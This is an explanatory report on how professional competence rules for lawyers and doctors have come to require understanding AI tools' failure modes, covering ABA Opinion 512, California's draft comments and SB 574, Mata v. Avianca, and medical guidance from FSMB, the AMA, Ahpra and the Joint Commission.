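# Professional Competence Rules That Require Knowing How AI Tools Fail

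## What competence rules are and how AI tools came under them

Lawyers, doctors, accountants, surveyors and members of other licensed professions owe a duty of competence, which means they must have the knowledge and skill their work needs. A professional body or state regulator writes this duty into a code of conduct as a competence rule, and can discipline members who fall short with anything from a private warning to the loss of a licence. In the last few years, these bodies and regulators have begun to apply competence rules to artificial intelligence, and many now tell their members to understand the limits of the AI tools they use.

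Competence rules are short and general. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2016), for instance, requires a lawyer to bring to each case the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". The amount of preparation required depends partly on the stakes. A lawyer new to a field can reach the required level by studying it or by working with someone who already knows it. According to *Competence*, an annotated edition of the American Bar Association's model rule, competence became an explicit ethical requirement in American law only after 1970, and the code that introduced it did not define the word.

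### Rules, opinions and guidance

Documents that say members of a profession "must" understand AI differ a good deal in how binding they are, depending on who wrote them.

Rules of professional conduct are binding. In the United States, each state's highest court (or another rule-setting body) adopts the rules for lawyers, and a disciplinary agency enforces them. Under North Dakota Courts' *Scope* (2006), the agency can open disciplinary proceedings over a breach. A client cannot sue on the breach alone, but a court may treat it as evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. *Scope* also requires those judging the lawyer to go by the facts as they stood at the time and to weigh how wilful and serious the breach was. The timing matters for AI tools because the technology changes quickly, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot in early 2023 had far less warning than one who does so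 today.

Most rules come with comments, whose weight is easy to misjudge. In North Dakota, a comment guides interpretation but adds no obligation. Raymond, in *No Comment*, found that the comments to the American Bar Association's model rules switch between mandatory and advisory wording, which confuses readers about their purpose. North Dakota's comment on technology, for example, uses "must" where the national model uses "should". Given the state's note on scope, the stronger verb probably changes little. A disciplinary case would still have to show that the lawyer lacked knowledge or skill that the client's matter called for.

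A formal ethics opinion is a committee's written view of how the existing rules apply to some kind of conduct. The Minnesota Supreme Court limited the force of such opinions in *In Re Admonition Issued in Panel File No. 99-42* (2001). A law firm had withheld a deposition transcript until the client repaid its cost, about $445, and the state's disciplinary director admonished the lawyer for going against an opinion of the Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board. The court reversed the admonition. It held that only the court could make rules, and that the board had written its opinions without the court's approval. An opinion that interprets an existing rule without adding a new one deserves "careful consideration", but discipline requires clear and convincing evidence that the lawyer broke a rule. The board had earlier warned lawyers that they might be disciplined for ignoring its opinions.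 Its *Opinion No. 1* (1972), as amended, now describes them as interpretations that do not bind the court. Courts in other states can give their own committees' opinions more or less weight.

Guidance from a professional association has even less authority. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31, but the guidelines are not rules of conduct. A court might still consult such a document as a sign of what careful lawyers do.

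Florida has both a binding rule and a proposed advisory opinion on lawyers' use of AI. According to State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, a Florida lawyer who signs a pleading now represents that they have verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced. The Florida Bar's proposed opinion covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human prompting. According to the draft that Robert (2026) described in December in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, these agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims. The opinion is worded more bluntly than the rule, but it will have less force even if the Bar adopts it.

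### The 2012 technology comment

In 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, added technology to lawyers' duty of competence by amending Comment 8 to its Model Rule 1.1. The developments a lawyer should keep up with now include the "benefits and risks" of technology that bears on legal work. Perlman wrote in *The Twenty-First Century Lawyer's Evolving Ethical Duty of Competence* (2014) that the model rules had not mentioned technology before. Perlman had been chief reporter of the commission that proposed the change, and wrote that its members left the wording vague on purpose because they could not foresee which skills lawyers would need.

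The skills he listed in 2014 were protecting client files from hackers, handling electronic evidence, marketing online and searching the internet. One of his cases involved an Iowa lawyer whose client received an email from Nigeria promising an inheritance of nearly $19 million once $177,660 in taxes was paid. The lawyer raised the money from other clients, who lost it. One criticism in the disciplinary case was that a "cursory internet search" would have exposed the scam.

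The ABA's model rules have no force until a state adopts them. According to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, 40 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico have adopted the technology comment in some form. All 40 states did so before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So when generative AI reached law offices, most American lawyers were already expected to keep up with the risks of their tools, though nobody had written the comment with generative AI in mind. Some lawyers now want something more specific. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* describes a proposal to add AI provisions to the model rules themselves.

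### The terms

Generative AI means tools that create new text, images, audio, video or software code in response to a user's instructions. This is roughly the definition in the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, as summarised by Muchman (2024), a member of the committee that issued it. A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text which words tend to follow which. It builds its answers from those patterns, so it can produce a made-up court citation that fits them as well as a real one.

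When that happens, the result is a hallucination, which is plausible output that has no basis in fact, or none in the source it is supposed to be based on. Hallucination is one of many failure modes, or ways an AI system can fail to do its job. Others include a summary that leaves out an important clause and a transcript that turns "hypertension" into "hypotension".

The remaining terms concern the person using the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for contrary evidence, or even despite having seen it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Someone who learns to distrust everything a tool produces will accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. The technology comment covers benefits as well as risks, so in principle it covers under-reliance too. In practice, the pressure has mostly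 been to avoid over-reliance. Perlman thought in 2014 that lawyers had no ethical duty to use the new tools, "at least not yet", and ten years later Muchman still considered it too early to say that competent work requires generative AI.

### Mata v. Avianca

The case that brought hallucination to the legal profession's attention was *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. According to the federal judge's order (Castel, 2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took to be "like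 a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then to provide case law, then to show him more cases. Six of the decisions it produced did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. The two lawyers sent in excerpts, which had also come from ChatGPT, and did not admit where the cases came from until May 25. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

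Castel decided the case under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, not the competence rule, although New York had had the technology comment since 2015. Under Rule 11, anyone who presents a filing to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, without a motion from Avianca, he also had to find bad faith, which is more serious than careless research. He based that finding largely on how the lawyers behaved after they were warned, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had owned up promptly. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. *Mata* is therefore poor authority for the idea that ignorance of AI is by itself a breach of duty.

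The firm had arranged a mandatory course for its lawyers on technological competence and AI, so Castel thought ordering more education would be redundant. His order contains no finding on whether such a course would change how anyone used future tools.

### Know, check, tell, organise

Rules about AI can require four things of a professional: to know how the tool fails, to check what it produces, to tell the client or the court about its use, and to organise the practice around it through policies, registers of tools and staff training. The New York guidelines treat these separately, with one guideline on competence, another on diligence and verification, and others on disclosure and on the duties of firm managers. The mix varies between professions (a standard for surveyors goes so far as to name failure modes), and the four demands give a common basis for comparing them. In everyday work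 they look like this:

- Know: a doctor whose software drafts notes from recorded consultations is aware that it may describe an examination that never took place.
- Check: a junior lawyer opens every case in a draft brief in a legal database and reads the passage that the brief relies on.
- Tell: a client asks whether AI helped to write a contract, and the lawyer answers truthfully. On Muchman's reading of the ABA opinion, the lawyer has no choice about this once the client asks.
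- Organise: an accounting firm keeps a list of the AI tools its staff may use and gives out no login until the employee has had training.

Knowing and checking are easy to confuse because both look like carefulness. Florida's pleading rule only requires checking, so a lawyer who verifies every authority complies with it even without knowing what a language model is. Comment 8 concerns what a lawyer knows and doesn't prescribe any check.

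The two lawyers in *Mata* failed in different ways. Schwartz did try to check one decision, "Varghese". He testified that he had looked for the full text and couldn't find it. He cited it anyway because he did not believe that ChatGPT could make up a case, and he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access. If that account is true, the check worked, but Schwartz didn't know enough to interpret the result. Castel did not accept all of it. The testimony left unclear whether the search came before the March filing or only before the April one, and he called "highly dubious" Schwartz's claim that he had still believed in the cases until May. The account is therefore weak evidence of what Schwartz really thought, but it does show how someone could run the right search and learn nothing from it. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it said yes. Someone who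 understood how ChatGPT had produced the case would have given that answer no weight.

LoDuca made no check at all. He read the filing for "flow" and large grammatical errors, and otherwise trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. He didn't need to understand AI to do better, since reading the "Varghese" opinion would have been enough. Castel pointed out that its opening passages alone would have shown it was fake, because the opinion starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man whom the airline had refused to board.

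For other errors, it matters which check the person chooses. Schwartz said he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in the firm's database. But of the real decisions cited in the filing, Castel found only one that fully supported the point it was cited for, and another that partly did. A lawyer who only confirms that cases exist will catch the invented ones but miss the real ones that the tool has misdescribed. To catch those, the lawyer has to know that the tool can also misdescribe real cases, and so read them. Failure-mode literacy is this kind of practical knowledge, enough to pick the right check for the task.

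Knowing how AI tools fail also doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will check their output. A lawyer who understands hallucination well may still sign a brief without opening any of the cases it cites, which leaves the client no better off than Mata was. The duties to know and to check also leave different evidence. A firm can record which citations someone opened and when, but finding out what that person understood requires testing them.

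## What lawyers must know and check

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion isn't binding and leaves much to lawyers' judgment, but it is clearer than the 2012 technology comment about what they should know about a tool and how closely they should check its output. California has spent more than a year trying to write something firmer, and its drafters have already changed their approach once.

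### ABA Formal Opinion 512

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses generative AI needs a "reasonable understanding" of what the specific tool can and can't do, but doesn't have to be an expert in the technology. A lawyer whose firm uses a program to summarise leases would need to know, for instance, whether the program reads the schedules at the back of a lease or only the main text. It wouldn't be enough to know that chatbots sometimes invent cases.

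Lawyers can acquire this understanding themselves or draw on an expert's, which helps sole practitioners who have no means of examining software. But the committee didn't say how much of the expert's knowledge has to reach the person using the tool. If a firm's technology director knows that the lease program skips schedules and never tells the junior lawyers, the firm has the knowledge in some sense, but a junior lawyer will still check the wrong thing. The more sensible reading is that an expert's understanding counts only once it reaches whoever decides how to check the output.

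The committee also expected lawyers to keep learning, because the tools change quickly. It suggested reading about AI products for lawyers, taking courses and consulting people who know the technology. The same advice applies to learning how the tools fail, because the opinion's account of that dates from the middle of 2024. The committee wrote that a tool may give unreliable, incomplete or discriminatory answers if its training data is thin, old or biased. Tools may also combine accurate pieces of information into a false statement, or hallucinate.

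All three are real failures, but the descriptions are too general to help much with choosing a check. "Incomplete", for example, would cover a lease summary that omits the tenant's right to end the lease early. Someone reading only the summary would not notice the omission, so they would have to compare it with the lease.

In the committee's view, how much checking the competence rule requires depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts may not have to reread every contract it later summarises. The committee also thought a lawyer might need to check less when using a tool designed for legal practice, particularly if past experience gives good reason to rely on it.

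That last point is the weakest part of the opinion. A product's being designed for lawyers is very little evidence of how often it is wrong. Past experience is better evidence, but only if the lawyer checked the earlier output. A lawyer who has used a research tool for 200 memos without opening any of the cases doesn't know how often it was wrong, even if nobody complained.

The right amount of checking depends on the tool, so a lawyer who knows nothing about the tool can't work out how much to check. The only safe course is to check everything, which for many tasks removes the reason for using AI. Under Opinion 512, then, lawyers need to understand a tool mainly so that they are allowed to check less than all of its output.

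### California's first draft

The State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, published non-binding guidance on generative AI in November 2023. In a letter of August 22, 2025, the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of that guidance into the comments to the Rules of Professional Conduct. The court also wanted it to consider adding guidance on AI agents. The court's stated aim was to make sure that lawyers across the state knew about the guidance. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) includes the letter as an attachment.

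The State Bar's ethics committee has proposed changes only to the comments, not to the text of the rules. Under California's Rule 1.0, comments serve only to help interpret the rules and are not a basis for discipline. Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the proposals create no new duties and only spell out what most states' rules already imply. If that's right, the proposed comments will matter mainly as a guide to what a competent lawyer does, which a disciplinary body or a court might consult when applying the rule itself.

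The committee approved its first draft on March 13, 2026. In the draft, a new comment to the competence rule applied to any technology a lawyer uses. According to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), lawyers would have had to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also included a comment on candour towards courts, which would require lawyers to ensure, before filing a document, that it cites no authority that is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context.

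A duty to verify any output spares lawyers from having to judge how reliable a tool is, but it is very demanding if read literally. Suppose an AI tool sorts 20,000 emails by relevance to a lawsuit. At a minute per email, a lawyer would need about 330 hours to review them independently, and the point of buying the tool was to avoid those hours. The comment also applied to technology in general, so it would have covered the sums in a spreadsheet and the filing deadlines in calendar software. The State Bar would presumably never have pursued anyone for trusting a spreadsheet, but when lawyers break a rule every day without consequence, they have to guess which parts of it matter.

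### The June revision

The committee replaced that wording on June 12, after the first round of public comments. According to the State Bar of California's summary, the revised comment calls for professional judgment about all aspects of using technology, including inputs and outputs. The strict duty to verify now applies only to legal authorities. Lawyers must confirm that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, whether they are writing to a court, a client or another party.

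Adding inputs was an improvement. In *Mata*, Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue only his client's side, so the prompt itself invited a one-sided answer. If a lawyer uploads only three of a contract's four amendments, the summary may describe those three accurately and still be wrong about what the contract now requires.

The June text, however, drops the express duty to verify anything other than legal authorities. Lawyers would use their own judgment about whether and how to check a translated email, a summary of a witness's testimony or a calculation of damages. This is close to Opinion 512's position and has the same difficulty, because judging an output well depends on knowing how the tool tends to fail.

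The draft comment on confidentiality is more specific about what a lawyer should find out. Under it, a lawyer who puts client information into an AI tool reveals that information if doing so creates a substantial risk of misuse. To judge that risk, the lawyer should consider whether the provider keeps the data or trains models on it, what security is in place, and who else might gain access. A lawyer can look for the answers in the provider's terms or ask its staff. The summary of the June text mentions no similar list in the competence comment. Such a list could have covered where a tool gets its material, what it does when it finds nothing, and which errors it commonly makes.

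The committee also changed the comment on telling clients about AI. Under the March version, lawyers would have had to give clients enough information to make informed decisions whenever AI created a significant risk or materially affected the representation. Under the June version, lawyers should evaluate what they need to tell clients, considering factors such as how new the technology is and how sophisticated the client is. In the first round of public comment, Morris (2026, *Supplemental Public Comment*) recommended clarifying the communication and confidentiality standards, then submitted further comments in the second round.

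Some critics thought the committee had avoided the harder question of agents. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, which includes a description of the legal-services company Steno, points out that the draft never uses the term "agentic AI", although the Supreme Court had specifically raised it. The committee addressed agents in its separate guidance, and the draft's word "technology" is broad enough to include them. The criticism still has some force because more lawyers are likely to read the comments to the rules than a guidance document.

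The amendments are not final. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists a further comment period that closes on January 12, 2027. Anyone relying on the June wording should compare it with the proposal now posted.

### Senate Bill 574

While the committee was still consulting, California's legislature passed its own requirements in Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 30, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). Because it is a statute, it will bind lawyers whatever happens to the comments.

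*SB 574* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows lawyers to use generative AI to assist them but not to delegate the practice of law to it. They must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of the AI's outputs and to correct errors in any material they use. The ethics committee had removed a general duty to verify output in June, but a milder version returned in September.

The standard is stricter for citations in court filings. A lawyer responsible for submitting a filing must personally verify every citation in it. The law firm Holland & Knight, whose analysis Carolino reported, noted that this includes citations that came from a paralegal or an old brief. Lawyers who never use AI will therefore have to comply too.

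The statute does not define "verified". An earlier version of the bill, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), would have required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but legislators later removed "read". They also changed "the attorney" to "an attorney", which seems to let several lawyers on a case divide the citations between them. A lawyer might now argue that finding a case in a database is enough to verify it. Holland & Knight took a stricter view of the statute's general duty to verify AI output. It thought reasonable verification may include confirming that an authority exists, is still good law and supports the point it is cited for. That last check requires reading at least the relevant part of the case, and it would have caught most of the real but misdescribed cases in *Mata*.

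Lawyers must also disclose their use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit, a requirement that is easy to miss because the official digest leaves it out. The statute does not expressly require lawyers to understand how a tool works, although it preserves their existing duty of competence. The closest provision bans them from entering confidential information into a system unless access is restricted to the lawyer and authorised people who must keep it confidential, so they have to know who can see what they type.

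| California text | Checking output in general | Checking legal authorities |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft comments | Independently review and verify any output used for a client | Before filing, confirm that authorities exist and that the document states them accurately and in context |
| Practical Guidance, May 2026 | Review, verify and correct output used in legal services | Check all AI output, including citations, before it goes to a court |
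| June 2026 draft comments | Exercise professional judgment about inputs and outputs | Confirm existence and accuracy for courts, clients and other parties |
| SB 574, from January 2027 | Take reasonable steps to verify generative AI output and correct errors | Personally verify every citation in a court filing, whatever its source |

### California's 2026 guidance

The table includes the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced the 2023 guidance. The trustees approved it in May, a month before the ethics committee softened the draft comment. The guidance is not binding, but it gives more detail than the comments on what a lawyer should know.

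The guidance divides competence into two duties. Before using a system in legal work, a lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations, and material risks and benefits. Afterwards, the lawyer must review, verify and correct its output. The first duty resembles Opinion 512's "reasonable understanding" but usefully adds data sources and timing. A lawyer can learn a lot about a tool's likely errors from its data sources. If a tool searches a legal database that the provider last updated in June, it will miss a July decision that overruled one of its results, even though every citation it gives is genuine. On timing, the lawyer must understand the tool before using it on a client's matter.

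The drafters also noted that generative AI encourages users to trust it because it sounds confident and imitates human responses. This suggests that the tone of an answer is a poor guide to how closely to check it.

In the marked-up version that Mohebbi and Brewer attached, the committee takes a firmer tone than in 2023. It now writes that lawyers "must," rather than "should," understand the risks and benefits of their technology. It also cut a sentence telling readers to treat the document as guiding principles and not as best practices. Neither edit changes the document's legal status.

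Lawyers must also reassess a system when using it for a new kind of legal task, and from time to time because providers update their models. This is more specific than a general duty to keep up. A lawyer who tested a tool on leases in January would have to reassess it before using it on loan agreements, or after the provider changed the underlying model in March. In practice, reassessing a tool after a model change depends on the provider telling its customers about the change.

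### Agents

A lawyer can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may send an email before the lawyer has seen it. Because checking the output can come too late, the lawyer has to learn more about an agent before switching it on.

California's guidance asks lawyers to understand how far an agent can act by itself, when it may act without a prompt, what data it can reach, how it retrieves information and what safeguards prevent mistakes. They should also understand its "common failure modes", which the guidance doesn't list. The guidance does warn that an agent can compound the harm from hallucinations, presumably because it may act on an invented fact in later steps. Another concern it raises is that an agent would end up making strategic choices. For example, an agent drafting a response to the other side's document requests might decide which objections are worth raising.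 A lawyer reviewing the finished draft might never think about the objections it left out.

In an example from the Florida Bar's proposed opinion, quoted by Robert, a lawyer gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage a calendar. The agent could assign other agents to read the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. The opinion says each of these tasks "presents its own risks". The transcription agent could get a settlement figure wrong, and the one that notifies people could send a confidential agenda to the other side. A lawyer who pictures a single scheduling tool might miss these risks and consider only a double booking. The lawyer can correct the transcript later but can't undo the disclosure, so the useful precaution is to stop the agent from sending anything without approval.

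The three bodies differ on what lawyers may hand over to AI. Opinion 512 warns lawyers against leaving legal advice or the negotiation of a client's claim to an AI tool alone. California's guidance bars agents from giving legal advice or making substantive legal decisions without "meaningful attorney supervision" and review, and bars them outright from filing documents or communicating with a court autonomously. Florida's draft goes furthest, since its ban on negotiating claims apparently applies even when a lawyer is supervising. A flat ban is easier to follow and enforce, but it applies no matter how good or closely supervised the agent is. Robert reported that a committee would vote on the draft in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring if it passes.

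New York and California also discuss AI agents under different duties. The New York State Bar Association lists its guideline on agentic AI among those on firm management and supervision, right after one covering nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. California's committee discusses agents under competence and notes that competence requires a lawyer to supervise them. This difference could affect who needs to understand agents. A firm might satisfy the rules largely through policies and oversight if an agent resembles an assistant, but if using one is a matter of competence, each lawyer who does so needs to understand it.

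### England and Australia

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, published guidance on large language models in January 2024 that includes a risk the American documents mostly omit. Alongside hallucination and bias, it lists anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a program as though it had human characteristics. A barrister who thinks of a chatbot as a junior colleague may expect it to admit when it is unsure. Schwartz made this kind of mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether the "Varghese" case was real and accepted its answer.

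In December 2024, legal regulators in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia issued a joint statement advising lawyers to limit AI to work that is lower in risk and easier to verify, such as drafting a polite email or suggesting a structure for an argument. They said lawyers should not use it for higher-risk work, such as translating advice into another language or analysing an unfamiliar area of law.

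The translation example shows why this approach is sensible. A lawyer who can't read Vietnamese can't review a Vietnamese translation, so telling them to verify it achieves nothing unless they hire someone who can. The advice on unfamiliar areas of law seems too broad, because a lawyer who uses AI to find the main statutes in a new field and then reads them has checked the tool's work in the ordinary way. The risk is greater when the lawyer doesn't know the field well enough to notice that an important statute is missing.

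### What "reasonable understanding" rules out

Opinion 512 and California's guidance both set a standard of reasonable understanding, but neither gives an example of someone who falls short of it. Schwartz clearly does, since he thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. The documents give only some indication of who else would.

- A lawyer who knows that "AI hallucinates" and nothing else about the product they use would probably fall short, because both documents refer to the specific tool.
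- So would a lawyer whose knowledge is out of date, for instance because the firm's chatbot has since gained the ability to send emails.
- Relying on the seller's claims is risky. On confidentiality, California's guidance expects more than trust in "generalized marketing assurances", and it's hard to see why accuracy should be any different.

Lawyers do not need to know the mathematics behind a language model. Neither document requires them to know how often a tool is wrong, even though Opinion 512 ties the amount of checking to the tool's reliability. A lawyer could describe every failure on the committee's list and still not know whether to expect one error in ten summaries or one in a thousand.

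A workable test would be to ask the lawyer to name an error that the tool might make and their usual check would miss. For example, a lawyer who checks that every cited case exists should be able to say that the tool may misdescribe a real case. A lawyer who can't name such an error either has an excellent check or doesn't understand the tool, and a follow-up question or two would usually show which.

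Neither document explains how a lawyer should demonstrate this understanding to others. Opinion 512 suggests ways to acquire it, and California's guidance tells firms to train their staff and keep their policies current, but neither sets a test or asks for a record. Attending a course, even one a state requires, doesn't prove that a lawyer understands how the tools fail. Courts that make lawyers certify their filings mostly ask what the lawyer checked. As a result, what a lawyer understood will usually come up after something has gone wrong, when the lawyer has reason to remember knowing more or less than they did.

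A lawyer could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping a dated page of notes on each tool. The page would list the tool's sources, what it can do without approval, the errors the lawyer has found, and how the lawyer checks each kind of task. It would take perhaps an hour to write and a few minutes to update.

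## What doctors and hospitals must know and check

Doctors often find it harder to learn how an AI tool fails than lawyers, who can open the cases a research tool cites. This is because hospitals choose the software their doctors use, and some errors only become visible across thousands of patients. Some doctors may not know that they are using AI. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024) reports that physicians often don't find out when AI becomes part of their electronic records.

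The doctor still answers to a medical board for the patient's care. But much of the knowledge about how a tool fails is held by its developer, the hospital that tested it and, for some tools, the regulator that cleared it as a medical device.

### Where the duties come from

American medical boards license and discipline doctors but don't regulate software. That limit shapes *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a report by the boards' national federation, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). Delegates from all 70 state medical and osteopathic boards adopted the report in April 2024, according to FSMB's May 2 announcement (2024). The report isn't binding, but it is a fair guide to how a board might judge a complaint because nine of those boards had representatives on the committee that wrote it, according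 to JD Supra.

FSMB (2026) has since asked a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, especially on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. Such tools are already in use. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a proposed resolution with the association's existing policies attached, mentions a Utah pilot in which a company's AI can renew prescriptions independently.

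The AMA's policies mostly set out what it will lobby for, and have no legal force. Its main policy on AI, adopted on November 12, 2024, originally called for "a human in the loop" in most medical decisions. The current version calls for "a qualified human", meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A doctor who couldn't read a scan unaided would be no better placed to check the software's reading of it than the lawyer was to check the Vietnamese translation.

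The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, on guidance for hospitals called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. CHAI (2025) announced its release on September 17, 2025. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification that covers organisations but not products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A doctor can therefore learn little from a hospital's certification about how often its software is wrong.

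The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) explains how existing codes of conduct apply to AI in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. Ahpra last reviewed the version described here in August 2024. The guidance adds no new duties, but a practitioner who ignores it may well be breaching a code of conduct.

Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes on certain conditions. They must review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a way "consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board", and tell patients that they use the technology. A negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000, and a knowing one up to $25,000. After three or more violations, the practitioner's regulator can suspend or revoke their licence.

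| Document | Know | Check | Tell | Organise | Failures named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB, 2024 | A tool's design, training data and outputs | Review AI-made records; justify following or rejecting advice | Inform patients and get consent | Hospitals supply education and performance reports | Inaccurate records, bias |
| AMA, 2024 to 2026 | What the developer discloses; training recommended | Physician's final review | Disclose AI that affects care; note it in the record | Policies for generative AI | False answers, outdated or incomplete answers, bias |
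| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | Limits of the tool, through training by role | Hospital tests and monitors tools | Notify patients where appropriate | Governance, monitoring, incident reporting | Bias, poorer results on unfamiliar patients, changes after updates |
| Ahpra, 2024 | Product information, intended use, limits | Accuracy and relevance of scribe records; test tools before use | Inform patients; get consent for scribes | Know your role in the employer's arrangements | Bias |
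| Texas Legislature, 2025 | No express duty | Review all AI-made records | Disclose diagnostic use | No express duty | None |

None of the five lists omissions from a visit note among the failures to look for.

### What doctors must know about a tool

FSMB expects doctors to know enough about a tool's design, training data and outputs to assess its reliability and to identify and reduce bias. Few could do this for a commercial product by themselves, since the developer may keep the training data secret. Ahpra sets a more practical minimum. It says practitioners should read the product information, including how the developer trained the tool, which populations it was tested on, what it is for and where not to use it. A family doctor could do that in an evening if the vendor has written it all down.

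Vendors may not have done so. Under AMA policy, developers should disclose the intended patients, known limitations, the age and source of the training data, and evidence of how the tool performs, including at similar practices where relevant. Doctors and hospitals should think carefully before using a tool whose developer withholds this information. A regulator's clearance doesn't guarantee a useful label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, but the AMA found that the FDA had not tailored its labelling requirements to such devices.

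Bias gets the most attention. The Joint Commission and CHAI give the example of a tool developed mainly on data from younger, healthy patients, which may perform worse on older ones. A geriatrician who knows this can order another test when the tool finds nothing wrong, instead of treating the result as an ordinary negative. When the AMA wrote its 2024 report, a binding federal rule also required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA had strongly opposed the new liability this rule created.

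The AMA's policy is that doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. But in the report behind that policy, the AMA warned that a doctor who claims not to have understood the system will probably have a weaker defence. These positions are compatible because the policy describes what the AMA wants the law to be, while the warning describes what it expects courts to do. They are also compatible if a doctor who never opened the product information had "reason to know" what was in it.

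FSMB also expects doctors to account for how they use AI recommendations, a demand with no close equivalent for lawyers. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be ready to explain why, and a doctor who departs from it should record the reason. If the algorithm is too complex to explain step by step, the doctor should still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output. That is hard to take literally, because a doctor's account of why a neural network flagged one scan and not another will often be a guess. FSMB also asks doctors to explain why the advice was right for the particular patient, which they can do. This is the better test, because a doctor can't meet it just by repeating what the software recommended.

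FSMB also worries that doctors who underestimate AI may miss tools that would improve their patients' outcomes. The AMA opposes penalising doctors who don't use AI while the standards are unsettled.

### What hospitals must find out

A hospital can measure errors that are too rare for one doctor to notice. Suppose an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, drops a drug allergy from one note in 500. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would encounter the error about once every five weeks, and could easily miss it. A hospital with 300 such doctors would produce 12 of these notes every day. It could estimate the error rate by comparing a large enough sample of notes with the recordings, and warn its staff.

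The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to check AI tools both before buying them and after installing them. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how the tool was tested and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After installation, the hospital should keep testing the tool, because updates and changes in the incoming data can alter its performance. The hospital should also report safety events anonymously to an independent organisation, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

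The guidance is less convincing on how often to check tools. It calls for more frequent checks of tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, and allows periodic checks of those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks." An AI scribe looks like a documentation tool, but the next doctor may prescribe based on what it wrote. The guidance also tells hospitals to ask what could go wrong if a tool performs poorly, and by that test a scribe would belong closer to the clinical group.

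Hospitals also have to share their findings with doctors. The Joint Commission and CHAI expect hospitals to give users documentation and training suited to their role, and FSMB also wants doctors to have access to performance reports on individual tools. For example, a report that an AI scribe left out 4 of the 200 allergies mentioned in last month's audited visits would give a doctor a reason to check the allergies in the note, which is more useful than a slide that says "the scribe may make mistakes." CHAI's newer playbooks for hospitals include "Education, Training, and Feedback" as one of eight elements, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

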